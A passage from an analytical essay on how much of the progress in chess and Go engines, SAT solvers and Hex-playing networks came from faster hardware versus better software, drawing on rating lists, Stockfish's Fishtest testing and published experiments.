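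The testers link the machines by having programs on the new machine play programs with known ratings on the old one, then calculating the new ratings with the Elo formula. They also run some programs on both machines. Early on they often adjusted the list to match human ratings, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, and in August 2000 they lowered the whole list by 100 points. A researcher who compares the yearly leaders' ratings without correcting for this could mistake the drop for a loss of two years' progress.

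In 2008, after criticism that their computers were out of date, the testers moved from a single-core 1.2 GHz Athlon with 256 MB of memory to a quad-core 2.4 GHz Intel Q6600 with 2 GB of memory and a 64-bit operating system. Rybka 3, a much stronger version of the leading engine, appeared at about the same time. The top rating on the list rose by about 300 points, but it was impossible to tell from the yearly leaders alone how much of the gain came from Rybka.

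The full list printed in ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* (2008) resolves most of this question because it includes ratings for three programs on both machines.

| Program | Athlon | Q6600 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 | 2925 | not listed | – |
| Rybka 3 | 3066 | 3227 | 161 |
| Fritz 11 | 2919 | 3085 | 166 |
| Shredder 11 | 2913 | 3043 | 130 |

Rybka 3 on the Q6600 is rated 302 points higher than Rybka 2.3.1 on the Athlon. The new engine accounts for 141 of those points and the new machine for 161, or 53%. Rybka 3 had played only 190 games on the Athlon, so hardware's true share could be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

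The 53% depends on when the testers bought their new computer, though, and would have been smaller if they had bought one in 2004. A better comparison spreads the 161 points over the roughly six years between the releases of the two chips, which gives about 26 points a year from hardware. The list's leaders had been gaining about 50 points a year in all, so hardware again accounts for about half.

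AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* equates the jump to four years of ordinary progress and finds no other notable jump between 1984 and 2018. It follows Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) in attributing the jump partly to the new machine. Grace had noticed that two other rating lists also jumped when Rybka 3 appeared, although their testers had not changed machines, which confirms that much of the jump came from software.

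Later machines added less. The testers began using an AMD Ryzen 1800X in 2017 and first rated Komodo 11 on it, at 3406, after a little over 300 games against programs on the Q6600. In the TalkChess thread *In case you missed it*, Milos objected that most of the opponents were outdated and that two were older versions of Komodo. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) gives a cleaner comparison, with Arasan 23.4 rated 3524 on the Ryzen and 3439 on the Q6600. That is a gain of 85 points for a chip with twice the cores and one and a half times the clock speed. Replying to Chessqueen (2021), in *When PC double speed how do we calculate the Elo Gained?*, Kaufman made a similar guess of 70 points for a threefold speed-up in classical games and 100 in blitz.

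A rating list covering two machines could also show whether new software gains more on the faster one, as Christiano expected. Karlsson (2010), in *SSDF Rating List 2010-09-09*, reports that Fritz 12 gained 27 points over Fritz 11 on the Athlon and 37 on the faster Q6600. The difference is in the expected direction but well within the margin of error, which is about 30 points on each rating for most programs on the list.

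### Grace's half

Grace concludes that hardware produced roughly half of the progress in both games, after estimating the gain that faster machines alone would have produced, subtracting it from the total, and attributing the rest to software.

Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, but estimates of how much came from hardware differ widely. David Levy and Monroe Newborn argued in 1991 that a sixfold speed-up adds one ply of search, and that the best programs had gained about 200 points for each ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. That would mean software contributed nothing, which Grace found implausible. CCRL, however, rated the leading engine of 2013 some 256 points above the leader of 2006 on equal hardware, or about 37 points a year from software alone, which leaves little for hardware. Attributing half of the gain to hardware is a reasonable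 compromise, though Grace calls the estimates very noisy.

Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. In matches between programs, each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, enough to win about 65% of games, and fewer higher up. Attributing half of the improvement to hardware is probably too much, because the program Pachi gained less than a third as much per doubling against people.

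Across all six fields studied, Grace found software gains 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains, so software accounted for a third to a half of the combined gains.

### What it took to improve Stockfish

Rating histories can also show how much work a software gain costs. Erdil and colleagues examined this for Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. Their measure of output, A, is software efficiency: how many times less computation a version needs than an earlier one to play equally well. They worked it out from the developers' rating tests, counting every 99 points as a doubling. Their measure of input, I, is the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of volunteers' computers on which the developers try out changes. The model comes from the economics of growth:

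growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ measures how strongly extra testing speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the engine improves. The constant θ sets the overall pace. If testing grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Erdil and colleagues call this ratio *r*, the returns to research effort.

Fitting the full model to 255 measurements, allowing for sudden jumps, gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and *r* = 0.83 ± 0.15. At that value of *r*, efficiency would eventually grow by about 8% a year if testing kept growing by 10% a year. Dividing efficiency's growth rate of 55% a year by testing's 23% gives an *r* of 2.4, but that method works only once growth has settled down. Stockfish's had not, and its efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added NNUE.

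The input and output did not move together here, so the data can be used to separate λ from β, unlike the long chess series. If testing and progress were unrelated, the chance of seeing a link this strong would be about 0.4%. Erdil and colleagues still call the evidence weak, because faster improvement in Stockfish may lead people to test more.

Errors in the ratings also affect the efficiency figures. Stockfish 13 is 631 points above Stockfish 3 on the developers' scale, which converts to an 82-fold saving in computation, whereas hippke's direct matches gave a 32-fold saving. Over eight years, these correspond to efficiency doubling every 15 months and every 19 months, respectively. Games longer than hippke's might narrow the gap.

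### The time leap for logic solvers

Fichte and colleagues ran old and new SAT solvers on both old and new computers, a test that hardly anyone has done with chess engines. A SAT solver decides whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers use these programs to check chip designs, among other things.

The old machine was a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III. The new one was a 2019 server with two Intel Xeon processors running at up to 3 GHz. Each solver ran on one core and attempted the same 200 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per problem.

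| Solver | Solved on the 1999 PC | Solved on the 2019 server |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of the old solvers* | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the new solvers* | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old PC solved an average of 94 problems, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new server. In each group, 124 problems were solved by at least one of the three solvers. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

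In the table, new solvers on new hardware solve 138 more problems than old solvers on old hardware. New software alone adds 41 of these and new hardware alone adds 27. The remaining 70, about half, appear only when both are new. The split of credit depends on which improvement is counted first, and no fact about the solvers determines that order. Counting hardware first gives hardware 20% of the credit and software 80%, while counting software first gives hardware 70% and software 30%.

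Some of that joint gain clearly comes from adapting solvers to newer hardware. MapleSat19 won the 2019 solver contest and is the best of the six on the server, but on the old PC it barely beats Grasp, which is 23 years older. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's programmers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Grasp solves only three more problems on hardware twenty years newer.

The choice of problems may have helped the new solvers. The problems come from 2009 and 2012 contests, held after the old solvers were finished, and researchers have widely used them to tune newer solvers. Fichte and colleagues had to leave out the largest recent problems because the old PC could not hold them, and on the server the new solvers had few problems left to solve. For both reasons, the test probably understates what new software and new hardware can do together.

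### What a real old machine adds

Running the solvers on the server with a shorter time limit would not accurately imitate the 1999 PC, because no single slowdown factor fits every solver. Solvers store huge numbers of derived clauses and spend much of their time fetching them from memory. A Pentium III has a small cache, slow memory and 32-bit registers, so it slows a program that uses a lot of memory more than a compact one. A modern core keeps its large cache and fast memory even under a short time limit, which would favor solvers written for such cores. MapleSat19's poor result on the old PC might not have appeared in such a test.

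In chess, limiting the number of nodes removes part of this problem, but the tester still has to find out how many nodes the old machine searches. A guess based on clock speed can be far off, as hammerklavier's 486s showed.

Even the real PC was not quite a 1999 machine, because it ran a 2019 version of Linux with similarly recent compilers and had 1.5 GB of memory. The 512 MB limit corrects for the memory, since few Intel machines of about 2002 had more. On the server, some old solvers crashed when compiled for 64 bits, so Fichte and colleagues ran them as 32-bit programs. The source code of another old solver, siege, seems to be lost.

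### Why the shares disagree

| Estimate | Period | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, chess | 1957–2019 | 80 to 90% |
| Thompson and colleagues, Go | since 1990 | 49 to 85% |
| Grace, chess and Go | to 2013 | about 50% |
| Swedish list, jump of 2008 | one change of machine | 53% |
| Fichte and colleagues, logic solvers | about 1999–2019 | 20 to 70% |
| Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13 | 2013–2021 | 17 to 50% |

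The largest disagreement is over whether adaptation counts as hardware or software progress. Thompson and colleagues state that their figure for computing power includes the algorithm changes needed to make use of it. Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, wanted those changes counted separately. A match between an old and a new engine on a modern computer counts them as software progress, because the old engine lacks them. For the logic solvers, counting adaptation as hardware progress instead of software progress raises hardware's share from 20% to 70%, which covers most of the range in the table.

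Hardware also covers different things in these studies. The programs in the long chess series ran on whatever their makers could get, up to Deep Blue in 1997, so the regression counts spending on supercomputers as well as better chips. hippke compared processors costing under $1,000 each. The periods differ too. Between 2013 and 2021 a single core became only about twice as fast, while Stockfish's developers ran tests on a scale that nobody had in the 1980s. The hardware share could therefore have been low in those eight years and high in the decades before 1997, though the regression would have given a high share for the earlier period whether or not that was correct.

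## Whether the newer software could have been made earlier

A PC of 1994 could have run a version of Stockfish 8, given some work on the compiler, but that doesn't mean anyone could have written it then. Estimates of software's share of the progress can't be used to tell, because they credit software with everything the old engine lacks. Part of the difference is ideas that a programmer could have had and tested on the computers of the time. The rest is evaluation weights tuned over millions of test games and, since 2020, neural networks, both of which took enormous amounts of computing to produce.

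### Null moves and late move reductions

Chess programmers knew of the null move, in which one side passes to test whether its position is still good, about fifteen years before most of them used it. Hyatt (2000), in *Kuhn*, a forum thread about how chess programming advances, recalled first hearing of it at the 1977 world computer championship in Toronto. Mikhail Donskoy, who worked on the Soviet program Kaissa, overheard Hyatt describing a similar trick for finding threats and tried to explain what Kaissa did, but the event was hectic and Donskoy's English was limited, so they made little progress. By about 1981 Hyatt was using a simple form of the null move, after the researcher Don Beal had passed on a paper about it.

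Moreland (2000), in *Kuhn*, blamed the delay in adopting the null move on how people wrote about it. A 1989 article by Beal dealt mostly with quiescence search, and a 1990 publication about Hans Berliner's program was unenthusiastic. Moreland thought these writers had failed to mention how powerful the idea was. Most amateurs took up the null move only after Chrilly Donninger's 1993 article, and their programs became much stronger at once. Moreland doubted that the best programs gained, since their programmers already used the null move or had other ways of dropping bad moves. The Game AI Forum's site describes Fritz, the 1995 champion that Christiano proposed as the old engine, as built around the null move. The null move therefore accounts for none of the 50-fold saving between Fritz and Stockfish 8.

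Null-move pruning did benefit from faster machines. After a null move, the engine searches the rest of the line R plies less deeply than usual. Hyatt started Crafty with R = 2 when its blitz searches reached five or six plies. In a six-ply search, the null move uses one ply and the reduction takes two more, which leaves three, too few to show many mating attacks. Crafty overlooked threats that a beginner would have spotted. Hyatt switched between R = 1 and R = 2 for at least a year, until PCs were fast enough that such shallow searches no longer happened. By 2000 Crafty searched 10 to 12 plies in blitz and the failures had almost disappeared. A 1994 PC with three minutes a move would have searched perhaps two plies deeper than in blitz, so R = 2 was probably just becoming useful in serious games.

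Later improvements to the null move also did not depend on better hardware. The null move fails in zugzwang, a position in which passing would be better than any legal move. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2002) presents a variant that detects most of these cases and searches them again. On average, the variant searched a smaller tree than the standard method and found more tactics, and a programmer could add it to an existing engine by changing a few lines of code.

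Late move reductions became common around 2005. Some commercial programmers may have used something similar before, but they kept their code secret. Fabien Letouzey published the code of his engine, Fruit, which contained a simple version of the rule. Fruit searched a quiet move one ply less deeply if it came late in the list and had rarely worked elsewhere in the search. Other programmers could read the rule, try it and increase the reduction, until engines were cutting several plies. The search has to be deep enough to cut from, but Feh's matches at 120,000 nodes a move show that an engine with heavy reductions plays well at the speed of a mid-1990s PC.

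A programmer in 1990 who knew about both techniques could have added them in a few days, and the gain would have been large enough to see without much testing.

### Why small gains need so many games

Hyatt recalled that the null move with R = 2 was worth about 50 rating points to Crafty. Most changes to a modern engine are worth far less, and the number of games needed to detect a gain rises very quickly as the gain shrinks.

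Near an even score, a gain of *g* points raises the expected score per game by about 0.00144 × *g*. Single results scatter around the average by about 0.4 of a point, and the average of *N* games by 0.4/√*N*. A programmer who wants the gain to be twice as large as that scatter needs

*N* = (2 × 0.4 ÷ 0.00144*g*)² ≈ 300,000 ÷ *g*²

Eelco de Groot estimated that Stockfish's shortest test games correspond to 30 seconds a move on an old Pentium. At 60 moves a side, such a game would take the Pentium an hour.

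| Gain from a change | Games needed | Time on one 75 MHz Pentium |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | about 120 | 5 days |
| 10 points | about 3,000 | 4 months |
| 2 points | about 75,000 | nearly 9 years |

For the last row, Stockfish's developers use Fishtest, a system that Gary Linscott wrote and the project announced in 2013. It tests proposed code changes on volunteers' computers. According to Fishtest's documentation, these computers download the current version, the changed version and a set of opening positions, then compile both versions and play them against each other in the background. The server collects the results and applies a sequential probability ratio test, which checks after each batch of games whether the evidence for or against the change is strong enough to stop. The test rejects bad changes early, but it usually needs tens of thousands of games to accept a good one.

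In its first twelve months of testing on volunteers' computers, Stockfish gained 120 points, enough to take it to the top of the main rating lists. At the pace hippke measured for PCs in that decade, faster hardware would have taken four or five years to add as much. *Stockfish (chess)*, an encyclopedia article, puts the totals up to June 2026 at more than 10 billion games and 20,200 years of processor time, or about a minute per game. A processor core from around 2010 runs Stockfish some 200 times as fast as the 75 MHz Pentium, so the same games would have taken about 4 million years of processor time on those Pentiums. The volunteers' computers also needed the internet to receive their work, and SETI@home, an early volunteer computing project, began only in 1999.

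When it announced version 17.1, the Stockfish project called the reliable supply of testing resources "key for the progress of the engine".

### What the networks cost to train

Stockfish's developers made NNUE's first training data by having the version with the hand-written evaluation search a very large number of positions. They then trained the network to predict the results without the search. *SimpleChess 3.1.0*, the release notes of a one-author engine, describes the same process on a small scale. The first network learned only from the engine's hand-written evaluation. Each later network learned from games the engine played against itself, with scores from its own search. By the seventh generation, the data contained nothing from the hand-written formula.

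A rough calculation suggests that a big university department could have trained such a network in 1997. Suppose the training data is a billion positions, each scored by a search of 5,000 nodes. A 300 MHz Pentium II would run Stockfish at perhaps 70,000 nodes a second, so one PC would need a little over two years to score them all, and ten PCs about three months. Training takes something like 100,000 operations each time a position passes through the network, so ten billion passes would take one PC about four months. These inputs are guesses, and the total could easily be ten times larger, but a big department could still have done the work.

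Such a department lacked the network design, which the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu devised for shogi in 2018, and an engine as good as Stockfish to train it, since Stockfish's evaluation formula was a product of Fishtest. According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the Lichess blog post *SF wiki exploration*, the old evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the networks when the developers removed it in August 2023. By then the developers were also training the networks on positions that Leela Chess Zero had evaluated, so the networks depended on Leela's training too.

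Leela's training took far more computation. According to an estimate in the notes published with Leela Zero, its Go counterpart, repeating the training of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero would take about 1,700 years on ordinary home hardware, so both projects recruited volunteers. By late 2022, Leela Chess Zero had played more than a billion games against itself. If each game had 100 positions and each position took 400 evaluations of a 20×256 network, that makes about 6 × 10²² multiplications, which no machine in the 1990s could have done.

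KataGo is a more interesting case, because better methods greatly reduced the computation needed to train it. Facebook used about 2,000 graphics cards for two weeks to train ELF OpenGo. Within about a year, Wu's first main run passed ELF after 19 days on fewer than 30 cards. That is about 1.4 years of a single card's time, roughly a fiftieth of what ELF used. Wu's cards were Nvidia V100s, which have a theoretical speed of about 14 trillion operations a second. If they reached a tenth of that speed, as assumed above for the GTX 480, the run took about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Deep Blue's ordinary processors would have needed 170 years for that at their full rated speed. ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, would have needed nearly two years.

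Gaming cards from 2010, however, could have repeated Wu's run in three months. A V100 is as fast as 10 to 20 GTX 480s, so the run would have needed between 60 and 120 of those cards. Hardware was therefore fast enough for training as well as playing five years before AlphaGo, for anyone who had known Wu's methods. But Wu started from DeepMind's published recipe, which had come out of much larger runs, and then used more computing to find out which changes to it helped.

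### An exchange rate from the game of Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much running compute a developer can save by using more compute in training. It studied Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has very simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so the ratings have a fixed upper limit.

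Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and training them took about 500 hours of graphics-card time in total. Jones saved copies at different stages of training and rated them in matches of 1,024 games. In the range where more training compute improves play, ten times as much compute adds 500 rating points, so a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two games in three.

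Jones then took networks trained for the 9×9 board and varied the search during play from 1 node to 512. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a network could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. In a formula,

playing compute needed ∝ (training compute)^−1.18

until the search shrinks to a single node and can't shrink further. A network that needs 480 nodes a move would, after ten times the training, need 32. Jones had expected computing during play to be much the cheaper of the two. The explanation offered is that a search has to find a good move in one position only, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

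Results from other games agree in part. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, and that strength grows predictably with network size. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), they compared their curve with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which both fell well below it. If the curve holds for Go and chess, DeepMind could have trained stronger players in the same time by using networks up to a hundred times larger and stopping sooner. They point out that small networks are still attractive when time per move is limited, as it would be on an old PC.

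### How much of the problem Stockfish 8 removes

Christiano wanted to know what human research effort achieves because he was thinking about what would happen if AI systems did the research. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he warned that knowledge extracted with large computers could make the return on that effort look much too high. He chose Stockfish 8 over a later version to keep such knowledge out, and that choice does exclude the neural network added in later versions.

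The 50-fold saving Christiano read from hippke's graphs includes gains that took a good deal of compute to develop. Stockfish 8 came out in late 2016, after three and a half years of testing on Fishtest, Stockfish's testing framework. If the volume of testing grew by 23% a year, as Erdil and colleagues found, about 7% of the total up to June 2026 had been done by then. That is some 1,400 years of processor time, or roughly 280,000 years on the 75 MHz Pentium, which no developer in 1995 could have matched.

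At Jones's exponent of 1.18, a 50-fold saving takes only 28 times as much development compute. Erdil and colleagues' *r* of 0.83 for Stockfish is almost equivalent to that exponent, since it is the power of testing with which efficiency grows in the long run. At that rate, a 50-fold saving takes about 110 times as much. PCs became more than 1,000 times faster between 1995 and 2015, so on either figure the growth in the developers' own computers would be enough to account for all of the saving.

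That can't be quite right, because the same arithmetic predicts too large a saving. A thousandfold increase in development compute should have cut the computing needed to play at Fritz's level more than 300-fold at Erdil's rate and more than 3,000-fold at Jones's, but the graphs showed a 50-fold cut. A hand-written formula has far fewer numbers to adjust than a network, so extra computing probably stops helping much sooner. The testing also depended on people, who had to think of each change before the volunteers' computers could try it. The 50-fold saving is best read as an upper limit on what better ideas alone would have given Fritz's programmers. The true figure could be quite a bit lower, and nobody has measured it.

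One way to measure this would be to give Stockfish's existing search an evaluation tuned with no more computing than a 1995 programmer had, then repeat hippke's matches against Fritz.

### Memory and speed, or better ideas

On TalkChess, Christopher Whittington and Thorsten Czub have argued that even the ideas in newer engines depended on hardware. Whittington points to memory and to how much Stockfish learns about a position in its first milliseconds of search. Czub gave a longer list of examples in *The future of computer chess* in November 2025. He wrote that floppy disks allowed bigger opening books than tape, and books that could grow as the program learned. Endgame tables needed CDs and hard disks. Hash tables and bitboards (piece positions stored as 64-bit numbers) came in with 16-bit processors. Graphics cards made neural networks practical, and Czub regards Stockfish's NNUE as a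 side effect of Leela's success with neural networks.

The list is mostly right about what came when, but it is little guide to playing strength. By hippke's estimates, opening books and endgame tables add only a little. Czub also gave counterexamples, such as Mephisto III, an 8-bit machine that recognised opening positions however the players had reached them. Its program examined at most ten positions a second and won a championship title. Bitboards are a better example of the effect of hardware. Regan notes that programmers had discussed them since the late 1950s, but they won out decisively only with 64-bit processors.

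A commenter under Christiano's post similarly argued that KataGo's methods came from fairly old literature and that Go engines improved because hardware made neural networks practical. That argument doesn't easily explain Wu's 50-fold reduction in training compute.

Those on the other side cite the matches at unequal speeds, above all Fruit's loss to Stockfish despite having 1,000 times as much thinking time. These matches are evidence against the claim that new engines win because they run on faster machines. They don't show whether the engines could have been developed on older hardware, because giving Fruit more time equalises only the computing used during the game, and the Stockfish in that match had been developed with seven years of testing on Fishtest.

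Fruit is better evidence that ideas can advance without new hardware. Its release as open source in 2005 gave every programmer a clear example of a top engine that ran on the PCs they already had. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association ruled that Rybka, the leading engine in the years after Fruit, had copied from it, though some programmers still dispute the ruling. Donninger's article did something similar for the null move. In both cases the knowledge already existed in somebody's program, and publication let others read it.

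In *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek saw merit in both positions and described hardware and software as a causal loop that nobody can fully untangle. Stockfish's developers work with what is effectively a supercomputer, and their users run the result on laptops and phones. Kominek argued that today's Stockfish would not exist if the developers had had only phones to work on. Running it on an old machine continues this move from larger to smaller hardware. This description seems right to me for the tests on the 386, although it fits the evaluation weights much better than the search.

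### What experts expected in 1990

In 1988 HiTech, built by Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon University, became the first machine recognised as playing above a rating of 2400. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, came from a separate team at the same university and soon earned a grandmaster's rating of 2552. In 1990 members of the two groups published opposite forecasts, which Regan quotes side by side.

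After running large self-play experiments, Berliner and colleagues warned that earlier projections had repeatedly overestimated the real gains. They concluded that deeper search with the existing level of chess knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". Deep Thought's team expected that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, with important lines followed beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3400. Murray Campbell co-authored both papers. *Experiments with the Null-Move Heuristic*, an early study he had published with Gordon Goetsch, reported that the null move made the search faster with only a small chance of error.

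Deep Blue's rating fell between the forecasts. Its basic search was about 12 plies deep, and Regan estimated its 1997 rating at 2850 from its moves. The 3400 forecast resembles an extrapolation of Thompson's early results with Belle in which the gain per ply doesn't shrink with depth. Hans Moravec's chart puts Deep Thought's successor near 2700 at 11 plies. Reaching 3400 at 14 or 15 plies would take another 175 to 230 points per ply, about what Belle had gained at a third to a half of that depth.

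Berliner's forecast is harder to judge, because it applied only to search without more knowledge, and Deep Blue's team had added much knowledge for the rematch. PeSTO is a closer test. Its 768 piece-and-square values surely hold less chess knowledge than HiTech had, and it rates 3116 on CCRL's blitz list. Even if that is a few hundred points too high on the human scale, deep search with very little knowledge has reached Kasparov's level. It did so on modern processors, with a search that grows by a factor of about 2 per ply instead of 6.

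The second of those changes matters most for the old machines. Both forecasts, at least as Regan reports them, were about searching deeper with the existing methods and did not rely on that change. If the people who knew the subject best did not see in 1990 how much less computation a ply could need, it is not surprising that nobody had written such a program by 1994, even though most of the parts already existed.

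### Whether chess is a special case

Christiano proposed the exercise to learn about AI research in general, but one commenter under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* thought it would reveal little about that. The commenter argued that fields with unusually long records have had unusually slow progress, and that choosing chess for its smooth record means choosing a field without breakthroughs. Chess programs improved through an accumulation of narrow tricks. For some other problems, a single paper has cut the computing needed by twenty orders of magnitude, while for others people knew the method from the start and only hardware has improved.

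Christiano replied that he knew of very few huge breakthroughs in problems that people already cared about, and that machine learning too is "a slow accumulation of little tricks". He granted that board games attract early work because there is an obvious simple way to begin, but thought the same was true of logic solvers and of factoring large numbers. He considered it more important that chess has kept one measure of performance for decades, while image recognition researchers keep moving on to harder tests, a difference that makes the chess data cleaner but does not make chess a worse guide.

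The record supports the commenter on smoothness, since the largest jump AI Impacts found in chess ratings was worth only four years of ordinary progress. NNUE came after that study, but even its 250-point lead, which built up over three years, equals about five years of progress at the list's usual pace. Jones looked for sudden jumps in Hex, which might mark when a network learned some key insight, and found that strength rose smoothly with both computing power and board size, but noted that this might be peculiar to a game with such simple rules.

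Go is an awkward case for both of them. Like chess, it has a clear measure of strength, and programmers have worked on it for decades. Its programs improved steadily for three decades and then, with neural networks, went from strong amateur level to beating the world's best players within a few years. Someone who had studied only the steady decades would have badly misjudged what came next. Christiano's answer to such objections was to study more fields, as Grace had done with six, including factoring and logic solvers. But Grace also needed fields with long, well-measured records, so they were unlikely to include a problem that one paper had suddenly transformed.
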